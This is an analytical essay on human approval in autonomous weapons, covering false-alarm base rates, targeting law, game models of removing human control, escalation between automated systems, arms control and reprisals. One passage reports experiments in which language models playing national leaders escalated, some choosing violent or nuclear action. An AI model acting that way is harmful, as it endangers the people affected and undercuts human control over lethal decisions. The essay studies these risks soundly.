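A force can use the wrong base rate even in a real raid. The right one is the share of hostile objects among those that look like the one on the screen, at that place and time. Ryan's *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered* relays a US statement that Iran was attacking with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones when Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026. Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026) cites Wall Street Journal sources who said Kuwaiti forces were on maximum alert and declared the F-15Es hostile when they appeared on radar. The raid made it likely that an unknown drone was Iranian, but it was much weaker evidence about a fast jet, because America was flying many of those nearby.

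Jamming and radar clutter (unwanted echoes from terrain or birds, for example) make false alarms more common. They can also make the human less useful by blocking the radio calls and data that would expose a mistake. Bertuccelli adds that simulators did not train Patriot crews to deal with false targets. He wondered why crews who knew about these targets kept using the automatic mode, when one would normally expect them to demand stronger evidence. Perhaps they thought thousands of civilian deaths would be far worse than the loss of an aircraft's crew, or perhaps fear and time pressure affected them in ways the usual theory leaves out.

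Narrow firing criteria can bring false alarms back down. Phalanx checks, among other things, whether a target is getting closer to the ship, so an aircraft flying away would not meet its criteria, whether or not its IFF works. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) argues that Phalanx's automatic fire is safe because only offensive weapons could meet all the criteria. That may be too confident, since the paper also says that the force changes the criteria after an incident.

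An enemy can also fake a raid. Suppose a commander sees 50 apparent attackers among 100 tracks and switches to automatic fire, but 49 of the 50 are decoys without warheads. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the system fires at about one real attacker and 2.5 friends or civilians, and wastes interceptors on the decoys. Human approval would be the better choice if F were more than about 0.05 times M. The commander, who believes the raid is real, puts that break-even point at 2.5 times M, which is 50 times too high.

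Decoys can also make human approval look worse. In a real raid, they could take up so much of the crew's time that 40% of the attackers get through instead of 10%. F would then have to be about ten times M for approval to be worthwhile. An enemy can therefore exploit both a defender who always switches to automatic fire when the screen fills up and one who never does.

An adversary's lawbreaking can be a reason for more checking or for less. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, note that weaker armed groups have learned to blend in with civilians, which particularly hampers opponents committed to the law. This deception, which can be illegal, lowers p for each suspected fighter and so favors more checking. There is reason to check less when an adversary aims its missiles at cities, because that raises M.

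Errors can also be correlated, so that several checks fail together. Ralston found that adding three imperfect sensors could cut the share of friendly aircraft declared hostile from about 1% to 0.2% while the system still caught half of the hostile ones, but he assumed that all the sensors were independent. In his original example, the strongest evidence had a strength of 270, above the 81 he required when 90% of aircraft were friendly. If the data network only repeated the visual observer's report, the strength would fall to about 68, and even four sensors pointing to an enemy would not justify firing.

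The 80% in the example holds only if the human reviewer can see something the machine cannot. When USS Gettysburg mistakenly shot down an American jet in 2024, a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment contributed to the mistake, according to Air Force Times. A crew with those problems would not be a good check on a faulty track.

### Lives without an exchange rate

Schmitt and Schauss, specialists in the law of war, propose an inequality similar to the one above. They multiply the value of an attack's intended effect by the probability of achieving it, then compare the result with the value and probability of unintended harm. The two inequalities are the same if destroying an enemy achieves the intended effect and a shot fired at a friend is as likely to destroy its target as one fired at an enemy.

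They warn against using theirs mechanically, because nobody can put exact numbers on these values. It also covers only the risk of attacking the wrong target, while the proportionality rule requires a separate judgement about the incidental harm from attacking the right one. Some delegates who negotiated the rule in the 1970s objected that it compared things with no common measure. A single ratio of F to M has the same weakness, because it puts the death of a pilot, the death of a child and the loss of a radar on one scale. A commander who sets M at ten times F is making a moral and military judgement, and any result calculated from that ratio is no more reliable than the judgement.

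If M is nine times F, the formula allows a soldier to shoot a person who is almost 90% likely to be a civilian. Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, thinks this is wrong because killing someone is morally worse than failing to prevent a death. He would forbid soldiers to attack anyone they do not reasonably believe to be a combatant. The balance of losses could raise that standard but never lower it. Soldiers would have to accept the risks needed to meet the standard, or hold their fire.

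Schmitt and Schauss prefer their own balance because they think it fits existing law and military practice better. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires forces to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Under Britain's military manual, this rule applies only to "substantial doubt" and does not override a commander's duty to protect troops. But Schmitt and Schauss accept that mere speculation is never enough, so their balance also has a minimum, though a lower one than Haque's.

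Haque's minimum would matter most for a drone that searches for infantry on its own. In a village where few people are fighters, even a good classifier's alarms may be right no more than half the time, and that shouldn't be enough to kill someone, even when M is very high. In a raid where 95% of the flagged objects are missiles or attack drones, the minimum would rarely prevent a shot, and the balance of losses matters more.

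### Choosing for a place and an hour

If F equals M, then in the model, human approval is better in the quiet sky, and automatic fire is better than full human review in both raids. Always requiring approval would let about five more attackers through in each raid, but it would prevent two mistaken shots per jammed raid and one per 25 raids without jamming. Always allowing automatic fire would mean hitting about as many friends and civilians as enemies in the quiet sky.

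Standing rules can work where waiting is always much more harmful than a mistaken shot, or the reverse. A warship far from any air route, with missiles as the only likely threat, might reasonably keep its gun on automatic for days. A battery beside a busy airport might need human approval even during a raid. In most places the balance is less clear, and it shifts as friendly aircraft, civilian traffic and enemy weapons come and go.

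Ralston's method suits these places because a force has to calculate new thresholds only when the losses or the ratio of friends to enemies changes. Staff could prepare settings in advance for a quiet sky, a raid and a jammed raid, and the commander could choose among them. If a weapon arrives too quickly for anyone to change the setting, as the fastest sea-skimming missiles do, the commander has to choose the setting beforehand, based on the warning available then.

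The order to switch to automatic fire should require more evidence than a crowded radar screen, because an enemy can fill the screen with decoys. Requiring reports from observers near the border or from a different kind of sensor would make a raid harder to fake. The order should also expire after a few minutes unless someone renews it. Once the last attacker has gone, any new contact is less likely to be hostile, and a battery still on automatic may be as likely to hit a friend as an enemy the next time it fires.

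## The security dilemma: how one side's precaution becomes the other's threat

Adversaries change their weapons in response to a defender's precautions. A navy may let its guns fire automatically only so that its ships can survive a missile attack. But a rival navy sees ships that are harder to sink and may react faster in a clash, so it may set its own weapons to fire automatically too. Both can end up less safe, even if neither wanted to fight.

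### Where the idea comes from

John Herz, a German-born American political scientist, named this problem in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He described a "vicious circle" among states that have no higher authority to protect them. A state that fears attack builds up its power. Its neighbours can't be sure what the power is for, so they feel less secure and prepare for the worst, which gives the first state a new reason to be afraid.

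A security dilemma can arise even when neither side is aggressive. The theory therefore applies best to states that are arming against each other but not fighting, such as the United States and China. Once war begins, the two sides still respond to each other's weapons, but neither can reassure the other by showing peaceful intentions.

In 1978, Robert Jervis, another American political scientist, asked why the dilemma is severe in some periods and mild in others. According to *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, he argued that its severity depends on two variables. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage. If attacking is easier, a state that waits may lose before it can respond, so even a peaceful state has a reason to strike early. If defending is easier, two rivals can both feel safe. The second is whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If they can,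 a state can protect itself without alarming its neighbours.

In a naval agreement of 1922, Japan accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its islands in the western Pacific. Each navy could then defend its home waters but would have struggled to attack the other's. The limits also applied to things people could see, since spies and naval attachés can count battleships and notice a new fortress.

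Autonomous weapons are harder to place on either scale. A short-range gun like Phalanx cannot seize territory, so it is about as defensive as a weapon can be, but a ship it protects can also sail closer to another country's coast. A drone that searches for armoured vehicles can stop an invading column or destroy the tanks of the country being invaded.

It is also unclear whether autonomy favours attack or defence. Cheap drones have made it very dangerous to cross open ground in Ukraine, which helps the defender. But Sauer (2016), in *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, warned that small, stealthy or swarming autonomous weapons create new possibilities for disarming surprise attacks. Ukraine's raid on parked Russian bombers in 2025 showed how much a force can lose before its aircraft take off. If both sides keep valuable weapons where a swarm can reach them, each has a reason to strike first. Earlier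 judgements about which side a new weapon favours have proved unreliable. After the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, many analysts thought that cheap anti-tank missiles had given the advantage back to the defence, but they soon became unsure when they looked more closely at the fighting.

### A setting nobody can see

A Patriot battery in automatic mode looks the same as one in semi-automatic mode. Sauer (2021) points out in *Stepping back from the brink* that nobody can tell from the outside how much a weapon depends on human input. In a 2016 article, he had already asked how anyone could check that a particular weapon is not operating autonomously at a particular time, when full autonomy may depend only on a software switch.

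Even after a weapon has been used, it may be unclear whether it acted autonomously. A United Nations report said that a Turkish-made drone, the Kargu-2, had autonomously "hunted down" fighters in Libya in 2020. Turkey denied using it that way but seemed to accept that it could work autonomously, according to Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on unconventional weapons, in Brookings' *Applying arms-control frameworks to autonomous weapons*. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) adds that governments and manufacturers are often vague about what such drones can do and whether anyone has used their autonomous modes in combat.

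Each side therefore has to guess which safeguards the other has switched off, and military planners usually prepare for the worse possibility. In March 2016, Robert Work of the Pentagon said that America would not delegate lethal authority to a machine, except for things that happen faster than a human can react. But he added that America might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are", and would then have to decide how to compete. Carns later expressed a similar worry as a prediction.

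The reverse problem, which gets less attention, is that a state that keeps humans in the loop has no easy way to prove it. Carns can promise that Britain insists on human approval, but he also wants the ability to take the human out. A Russian planner who believes both statements still has to prepare for Britain to use that ability, and can reason about Britain exactly as Carns reasons about his own adversaries.

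States can also misjudge the balance of power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) observes that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. Two states may therefore disagree about who is ahead, and both may enter a war expecting to win. The paper is mainly about AI far more capable than any drone carries, but drones already pose the same problem. A satellite photograph may show a thousand of them on an airfield without revealing whether they need a thousand pilots or ten.

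### A model with two players

"Our adversaries will do it" sounds like a reason to remove the human in almost any circumstances. A small model shows when it is one. Suppose a defender and an adversary each decide whether to keep human approval or remove it, and give the situation in which both keep it a score of zero. Four numbers describe what removal changes:

- g0 is what a state gains by removing its human while the other side keeps its own.
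- g1 is what a state gains by removing its human after the other side has removed its own.
- c is what the state loses through its own additional mistakes, such as friendly fire and attacks on civilians.
- h is the harm that one side's removal does to the other.

If the adversary keeps a human in the loop, the defender scores 0 by doing the same and g0 − c by removing its own. If the adversary removes its human, the defender scores −h by keeping its own and g1 − c − h by removing it. The defender suffers the harm h from the adversary's automatic weapons either way, so h is no reason to copy them, however terrible it may be. Copying makes sense only if the defender's gain from it, g1, is greater than c.

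Let g0 be 2, g1 be 4 and h be 5, in arbitrary units, and vary only c:

| Loss from one's own mistakes (c) | Defender removes, adversary keeps | Defender keeps, adversary removes | Both remove | Defender's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −4 | −5 | −7 | Keep, whatever the adversary does |
| 3 | −1 | −5 | −4 | Do what the adversary does |
| 1 | +1 | −5 | −2 | Remove, whatever the adversary does |

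When c is 6, the adversary's removal of its human safeguard leaves the defender 5 worse off. If the defender then removes its own, its loss rises to 7, because doing so only adds more mistakes.

When c is 3, the defender's best choice depends on what the adversary does. If the adversary keeps its human, the defender should keep its own, because removing it would lower the defender's score from 0 to −1. If the adversary has removed its human, doing the same raises the defender's score from −5 to −4. Both sides are content to keep their humans as long as each trusts the other to do so, but if that trust fails, they can get stuck at −4.

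When c is 1, the defender does better by removing its human, whatever the adversary does. The same is true for the adversary, so both remove their humans and end up at −2, when keeping them would have left both at 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Hayadan's *Fear of aiding the enemy is hindering international agreements* reports that Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, used the term to describe the problem of limiting military AI. But removal does not always leave both sides worse off. If h were 2 instead of 5, both would end up at +1.

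Many people who say "they will do it" have the prisoner's dilemma in mind, but in that case the prediction doesn't affect the decision, because the defender would remove its human even if it were certain that the adversary would not. A prediction about the adversary can change the decision only when c lies between g0 and g1.

The adversary's removal of its human can even be a reason for the defender to put its own back. Carns's argument depends on automation being worth more against an automated enemy (g1) than against one that still has a human (g0). That is plausible if the enemy's weapons become too fast for people. But some of the advantage of speed comes from being faster than the opponent, and that part disappears once both are equally fast. If g0 were 4, g1 were 2 and c were 3, the defender should remove its human only while the adversary still has one.

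The two sides may also lose different amounts through mistakes. An adversary that doesn't care about killing civilians will count fewer of its errors as losses, so its c might be 1 while the defender's is 6. This adversary removes its human, but the defender should still keep its own, since removing that human would leave the defender with −7 instead of −5. The adversary's lack of scruples explains its own decision but doesn't change the defender's c.

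The values also differ between weapons. For a ship's gun that shoots at missiles over an empty sea, c is probably small and both gains are large, so two rival navies can both automate. The gun does little to anyone who isn't firing missiles at the ship, so h is small too, and neither navy has to regret that both automated. For a drone that hunts infantry in a village, c may exceed any likely gain. The middle case might fit uncrewed fighters or groups of interceptor drones. With people approving their shots, these could cope with human-controlled opponents but would lose to faster, automated ones. Even then, the defender's reason to automate is the speed of the enemy's weapons, whether or not the enemy obeys the law.

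Since a software setting is invisible, the defender usually has only a probability p that the adversary has removed its human. When g1 is larger than g0, removal is then worthwhile if

p > (c − g0) / (g1 − g0).

With c at 3 and the original gains of 2 and 4, this threshold is one half. An intelligence report that raises p from 40% to 60% would therefore reverse the decision, even if the report is false. If the adversary notices the change, its own estimate rises, and it has the same reason to respond. In this way, two states that both prefer to keep their humans can both end up removing them. A defender can reduce the danger by preparing an automatic mode but leaving it off until there is evidence of what the enemy's weapons actually do, although the preparations may alarm an adversary who sees them.

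### Competitors who cut safety

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied a related problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster, which would harm every team equally. The model also includes enmity, which is how much a team would hate to see a rival win safely. At maximum enmity, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

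More teams and more enmity generally make disaster more likely. More surprisingly, so can knowing the teams' capabilities. Suppose two teams have maximum enmity and their capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows either capability, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader can't set its safety level higher than its lead, or the other team could overtake it by taking fewer precautions. The average lead is one third, so the average risk rises to about 67%.

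States may still have reason to share some information about their autonomous weapons. *Racing to the Precipice* deals with information about how capable the rivals are, whereas in the two-player model each side is unsure whether the other has kept its safeguard. Reliable news that the adversary still has humans in the loop makes restraint easier when c lies between the two gains, but news that it has nearly caught up in drone technology may make restraint harder. A government that wants to be open with a rival should therefore be careful about what it discloses.

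In the model, the race also has only one winner, who gets everything, and a failure destroys the prize for all. Real armies keep competing after one of them fields the first autonomous drone, and a mistaken strike mostly harms the people near it. Any lead may also be short, because software is easy to copy and vulnerable to theft. Sauer thinks a lasting monopoly, like the one America once had in stealth aircraft, is very unlikely. A defender that counts on g0 should ask how many months it will last before the adversary catches up and the larger losses of mutual removal begin.

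### Is it an arms race?

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who led the drafting of America's first directive on autonomous weapons, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military competition in AI is not an arms race. Scholars normally use that term when rival states build up their forces at an abnormal pace in response to each other. Scharre found that military spending on AI was nowhere near that pace, since even generous estimates put it at around one per cent of the American defence budget. He also argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a battleship, so armies adopt it for many purposes that have little to do with a rival's weapons.

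His figures predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and more recent writers see faster competition. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point to the Pentagon's Replicator programme, which aimed to deploy thousands of uncrewed systems within two years, and to Chinese and Russian targets of 2028 to 2030 for the start of major military automation. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) says that arms-race dynamics are already observable and that regional wars worsen them by letting armies demonstrate and spread new AI weapons.

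None of this quite refutes Scharre. A country at war buys more weapons of all kinds, so Ukraine's rapid purchases of AI-guided drones do not show how states behave in peacetime. A target date also does not measure spending. There may well be an arms race in drones without one in military AI as a whole. To find out, someone would have to compare budgets over several years, but governments rarely publish what they spend on the software in a weapon.

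The dispute also matters less here than it first appears. Scharre thought that competition could still lead states to shorten testing, speed up warfare and lose human control, and he warned that believing in an arms race could itself make them cut corners. In the two-player model, ministers who keep announcing that adversaries will take humans out of the loop raise everyone's estimate of p. They may help bring about what they predict, even if military AI is a tiny part of the budget.

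### When automatic systems react to each other

Removing human control on both sides creates a danger that neither side would face alone. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer imagined two swarms of armed drones operating close together in a crisis. Each could destroy much of the other within seconds, so each side's software would have to respond to signs of an attack almost at once. Sunlight mistaken for a missile launch, an unexpected manoeuvre or a malfunction could then start an exchange of fire that nobody had ordered. No one could fully test for this in advance, because the two sides would not test their systems together.

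If each side's software answers a shot in half a second, 30 rounds of fire can pass before an operator who needs 15 seconds has understood the first one. Whether the exchange grows or dies out depends on how strongly each side responds. If each shot provokes half a shot in return on average, the firing stops almost immediately. At an average of one and a half shots in return, the tenth round comes after only five seconds and contains about 58 shots. Two systems could therefore go through a hundred tense encounters without trouble and then escalate out of control because someone had changed a setting.

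Altmann and Sauer compare this with automated trading. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes, then soon recovered most of the loss. A five-second automatic pause in trading on a Chicago futures exchange helped end the fall, and stock exchanges later cancelled some of the most absurd trades. Sauer accepts that regulation can partly control the problem in financial markets. Hostile armies have no equivalent of an exchange that can pause both sides, and nobody can undo a missile strike.

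The comparison suggests that such an escalation is possible but provides little evidence of how likely it is. Trading programs interact millions of times a day, while few encounters between hostile states' autonomous weapons are publicly known. A shooting incident also does not automatically become a war, because political leaders still have to decide whether to send more forces and may prefer to treat the incident as an accident.

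People have sometimes prevented escalation because they doubted a machine. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported several American nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged it a false alarm. According to Sauer, Petrov relied on a gut feeling, the oddness of the supposed attack and his experience of a system he did not fully trust. Sauer wrongly places the alarm during Able Archer, a NATO exercise held that November, but the mistake doesn't affect his point. However, Petrov had minutes to decide, and the crew of a warship under missile attack often has less time.

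Sauer's more recent example is a simulation that the head of the US Air Force presented in 2019. A satellite found an enemy ship and passed the data automatically through surveillance and command aircraft to an American destroyer. A human took part only in the decision to fire, aboard the destroyer. That person could still stop an error from earlier in the chain if they had some reason to suspect it.

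### RAND's wargame

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran a wargame to study escalation, which Yuna Wong and colleagues described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The players represented governments in a fictional East Asian crisis involving the United States, Japan, China and others, in which all the main forces had advanced autonomous systems. They made the political and military choices, including how much freedom to give their machines.

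Players used the autonomy settings as signals. Some put their forces on "full auto" to show resolve, much as a government might move an aircraft carrier towards a crisis. In one case this led to unwanted escalation. Systems in autonomous mode met a situation their commanders had not anticipated and "reacted with force" that no human had intended, according to the report, which Sauer quotes. The researchers concluded that the speed of autonomous systems could cause inadvertent escalation, and that machines may be poor at interpreting signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis.

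The finding about signalling is perhaps the most useful, because it contradicts what a government might expect. A commander who removes the human from the decision to look determined also loses the ability to adjust the response if the signal works and the other side starts to back down. The other side can't see the weapon's setting, so the commander has to announce it, and the announcement may look like a bluff or preparation for an attack.

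A single wargame cannot show how often this would happen. The players knew nobody would die, and real leaders might have been more careful or more frightened. The game's designers also had to decide how the imaginary machines would behave, so the accident partly reflects their assumptions. RAND presented the study as exploratory. It is good evidence that experienced people can overlook this kind of risk, but we can infer little from it about any real weapon.

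Researchers have run similar crises with language models making the decisions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Rivera and colleagues told five models to act as the leaders of imaginary countries. The models could negotiate, trade, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. All five escalated to some degree, at times suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action, although peaceful actions were more common. A later study of 12 newer models found similar behaviour. These experiments are relevant to AI that advises or replaces senior decision-makers, but we can learn very little from them about the software in a naval gun, which has no diplomatic options to choose from.

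Uncrewed weapons may also make crises calmer. If an enemy shoots down a drone, nobody dies and the government that lost it is under less pressure to retaliate. In June 2019, Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the deaths it would cause were out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. But Simmons-Edler and colleagues worry that a government may find it easier to start small conflicts if fewer of its own soldiers will die, and that some of those conflicts may grow.

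Both arguments depend on whether soldiers are physically present, not on who approves the shots. A remotely operated drone keeps soldiers out of danger as well as an autonomous one does. The calming effect in 2019 also depended on people having time to decide what to do next. A state that wants fewer incidents to become wars can therefore use uncrewed aircraft and still keep a person in the loop.

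### What inspections, announced limits and hotlines could do

Arms control treaties have covered weapons that look alike before. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, and the two were hard to tell apart from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz recount that inspectors distinguished them by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads. Both governments could check the measurement against objective standards.

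No comparable measurement exists for a software safeguard. Fujimoto and Benz note that methods for examining an AI system's internal workings are not yet mature enough to give conclusive evidence that experts would generally accept. Inspecting the code would also reveal military secrets, and the findings would be valid only until the next update. Even nuclear arms control is in poor condition. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

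In 2013, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a way for states to investigate an attack afterwards. Each weapon would keep a record of the attack, including the operator's decision, and its owner would regularly publish a short code calculated from the records. The code would not reveal what the records contained, but inspectors could use it to detect later changes to them. If an attack looked suspicious, inspectors could ask for the records from that time. This seems more practical than inspecting software, although a state could refuse to hand over the records or use a forbidden mode without recording it. Because the check happens after an attack, it also could not prevent the deaths in that attack.

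Imperfect verification can still be useful. Suppose the prisoner's dilemma scores in the table are monthly. A state that secretly removes its human gains 1 a month until the adversary discovers it and does the same, after which both lose 2 a month. Over a year, a state that cheated undetected for three months would gain 3 and then lose 18. It would come out ahead only if it kept the cheating secret for more than eight months. But inspectors can also wrongly accuse a state of cheating, and if its rival responds by removing its own human, the agreement collapses.

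States could make their promises easier to check by basing them on physical features. A gun bolted to a ship, a drone with a ten-minute battery and a launcher that cannot reach across the border are limited whatever their software does. Such limits restore the distinction between attack and defence that Jervis thought important. Kallenborn goes in this direction in a Brookings commentary, where he suggests stricter rules for riskier weapons, similar to the Chemical Weapons Convention's separate lists of chemicals. Guns that defend ships against missiles would be in the lowest tier, and offensive weapons that use machine learning to target people would be much higher. Military powers could then keep the automation they most fear losing, and they would have less reason to suspect each other of cheating.

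A government can announce limits without waiting for the deadlocked treaty talks. A navy might say that its guns fire automatically only at fast objects heading for its ships from within a few kilometres. Foreign pilots would know what to avoid, and over time they would see whether the guns behaved as promised. An enemy might exploit the announcement by sending slower drones, so the navy would need to leave the exact speed out of the announcement and require human approval before firing at slow objects.

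Wider promises have attracted less support. In February 2026, a conference in Spain on responsible military AI produced a non-binding pledge of human oversight, risk assessment and testing. Fewer than half of the countries attending signed it, and the United States and China did not, according to Hayadan. If the most powerful states will not make an unenforceable promise, they are unlikely to accept intrusive inspections soon. Even if they had signed, a rival would have learned little about any particular weapon.

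More modest measures to build confidence have a better record. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for their warships, including a ban on simulating attacks by aiming weapons at passing ships. Rivals could similarly agree to keep automatic systems a certain distance apart, warn each other of tests and explain accidents quickly. These rules would reduce surprise encounters, and both sides could see most violations.

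A hotline would help after an accident, but it is far too slow to stop one. Kempkey and colleagues argue that the superpowers survived Cold War proxy conflicts partly because they could communicate directly and had hours to decide. Two leaders can't talk during a five-second exchange of fire, but they could talk afterwards if their weapons paused after a set number of attacks. The same limit helps to contain a software fault. A force can build that pause into its own weapons without the adversary's agreement. A real attacker may use the pause to get through, so it suits patrols in a tense border area better than a ship in the middle of a missile attack.

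## Whether an adversary's violations release the defender from its own rules

A navy can reasonably make its guns faster because a rival's missiles are faster, but it is harder to justify taking less care over civilians because the rival does. Lawyers call making one's own restraint depend on the other side's "reciprocity". Whether a defender may rely on reciprocity depends on whether the rule is a duty under international humanitarian law, an arms treaty or a national policy.

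### Duties under humanitarian law

Most treaties are bargains. If two countries agree to cut tariffs and one raises them again, the other can usually do the same. Article 60 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) lets one side suspend or end a treaty after the other commits a "material breach", such as violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. But paragraph 5 of the article exempts provisions in humanitarian treaties that protect "the human person".

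A state therefore can't suspend the Geneva Conventions because its enemy violates them. These four treaties of 1949 protect wounded soldiers, shipwrecked sailors, prisoners of war and civilians in enemy hands. Article 1, which is the same in all four, requires states to respect the conventions and ensure respect for them "in all circumstances". EJIL: Talk!'s *Key Common Provisions and Protection of Civilians in the 2025 Commentary* notes that every state is now a party. The legal dispute over Article 1 that Hill-Cawthorne describes in *Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions* is about how far a state must go to make others comply, not whether it must comply itself.

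Leaving the conventions doesn't help a state at war either. The ILA Reporter, an Australian publication on international law, points out that the conventions limit withdrawal during a conflict. A withdrawal announced in wartime takes effect only after peace. Enemies also can't agree between themselves to give protected people less than the conventions require.

The First Additional Protocol of 1977 deals more directly with attacks. Its Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians, indiscriminate attacks and the use of civilians as shields. Under paragraph 8, one side's violation of these prohibitions does not release the other from its obligations to civilians, including the duty to take precautions. If an invader parks tanks beside an apartment block, the defender must still count the residents when judging whether an attack would be proportionate. The United States never ratified the protocol,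 so Article 51(8) does not bind it as a treaty rule, but it must still follow the Geneva Conventions and customary law, the rules that states generally follow and accept as law.

Defendants in war crimes trials have cited the other side's violations as a defence. Lawyers for Zoran Kupreškić and other Bosnian Croats, charged over the massacre of Muslim civilians in the village of Ahmići, pointed to atrocities by Muslim forces against Croats. In 2000, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that these were no excuse. Michael Schmitt, who discusses the case in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2023), writes that "you too" arguments have no place in international humanitarian law or international criminal law.

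Reciprocity still matters for whether a treaty applies between two states. The ICRC distinguishes this from the duty to respect a treaty that does apply, which doesn't depend on the other side's compliance. Britain and Russia are both parties to the 1977 protocol, so it would apply in a war between them. Iran has signed but not ratified it, so in a war with Iran, Britain's duties would come mainly from the Geneva Conventions and customary law, regardless of how Iran behaved.

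### Arms treaties and national policies

States can write an arms treaty so that an enemy's breach ends their obligations. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war. *Does One Illegality Merit Another?* describes a standard reservation under which the protocol stopped binding a state if an enemy state breached it. In effect, the treaty became a ban on using gas first. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 gave up this option by promising never to use chemical weapons "under any circumstances".

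Other arms treaties let a state leave after giving notice, and several European states have used such a clause to leave the landmine treaty. A future treaty on autonomous weapons could have any of these terms. If states add it to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons as a protocol, a withdrawal would take effect a year after notice, but a state at war when the year ends would stay bound until the war is over. Article 60(5) would probably also prevent suspension of any provisions that protect civilians. A government that wants to be free of the rules if an enemy cheats would have to negotiate that freedom in advance.

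National policy is much simpler. Britain could drop its requirement of human involvement at any time, because of how an adversary behaves or for any other reason. But it would still have to keep any human involvement that IHL requires.

### Belligerent reprisals

IHL has one real exception based on an enemy's violations, the belligerent reprisal, which is an otherwise unlawful act of war meant to make the enemy stop its violations. States accepted reprisals because they had few other ways to enforce the rules. A state already at war can't respond to a violation by starting to use force, so, as the ICRC explains, the traditional response left to it was to break the rules itself.

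Schmitt sets out the conditions that customary law attaches to a reprisal:

- The only permissible purpose is to make the enemy comply with IHL. Revenge and punishment don't count, and a state may not act in anticipation of violations that haven't happened.
- The state must have tried other means or have good reason to think they would fail. It normally has to warn the enemy first.
- The reprisal must be proportionate to the enemy's violation, although it need not be the same kind of act.
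- The decision belongs to the highest political or military level, not to local commanders.
- The reprisal must stop as soon as the enemy complies.

Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, adds in its guide to humanitarian law that commanders must take the usual precautions even during reprisals.

Treaties have reduced the list of permissible targets for reprisals. The Geneva Conventions ban reprisals against the wounded, prisoners of war and civilians in enemy hands. Article 51(6) of the 1977 protocol bans reprisal attacks on any civilians, and other articles extend the ban to homes, crops, drinking water, the environment, dams and nuclear power stations. The ICRC describes reprisals against civilians as "always prohibited", which is right for states that accepted the protocol without reservations. But the ICRC's own study of customary law found it difficult to conclude that a general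 ban had yet formed, though there was at least a trend towards one.

The Kupreškić judges went further and held that customary law protected all civilians from reprisals. Britain's military manual calls their reasoning "unconvincing" and says it goes against most of what states have done. An American naval handbook says reprisals against some enemy civilians may still be lawful. The best argument for this position is deterrence. Abraham Sofaer, then the State Department's legal adviser, said in 1987 that the protocol removed a threat that helped protect civilians on all sides.

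Britain also qualified its acceptance of the protocol. If an enemy makes serious and deliberate attacks on civilians, Britain will regard itself as entitled to take "measures otherwise prohibited". It may take them only to make the enemy stop, and only after the enemy has ignored a formal warning. The government must approve them at the highest level. The measures must be proportionate, end when the violations end and not include anything the Geneva Conventions forbid. Egypt, Germany and Italy declared that they would respond to violations with all means that international law allows, without saying which ones.

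Reprisals have been rare since 1949. Schmitt cites the Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s as a notable exception, in which each side attacked the other's cities and claimed a right of reprisal. The language of retaliation remains common, though. In April 2022, a cluster weapon killed 58 people at the railway station in Kramatorsk, Ukraine, where civilians were trying to flee the war. Someone had painted words on the weapon that Schmitt translates as "payback for our children", but the attack met none of the conditions for a reprisal.

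### Could an unsupervised weapon be a reprisal?

Suppose a defender announces that it will let its drones strike without human approval because the enemy shells towns. If the drones can still distinguish soldiers from civilians, and their use meets the other rules, the change is lawful without the exception. If they can't, the change will harm civilians, and the protocol forbids reprisals against civilians.

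Britain's reservation gives it only slightly more room for reprisals. A drone that attacks every person it detects will eventually attack a soldier who is wounded or surrendering. The Geneva Conventions forbid reprisals against the wounded and prisoners, and the reservation does not lift that ban.

Carns's argument also fails the other conditions for a reprisal. "Our adversaries won't care" is a prediction, and nobody may carry out a reprisal for a violation that hasn't happened. An adversary that removes human approval from its own weapons has not necessarily violated IHL. Carns also wants the option so that British forces can fight effectively, but the only lawful purpose of a reprisal is to make the enemy obey the law. And if an officer can switch off approval when a raid begins, the decision is tactical and made far below cabinet level.

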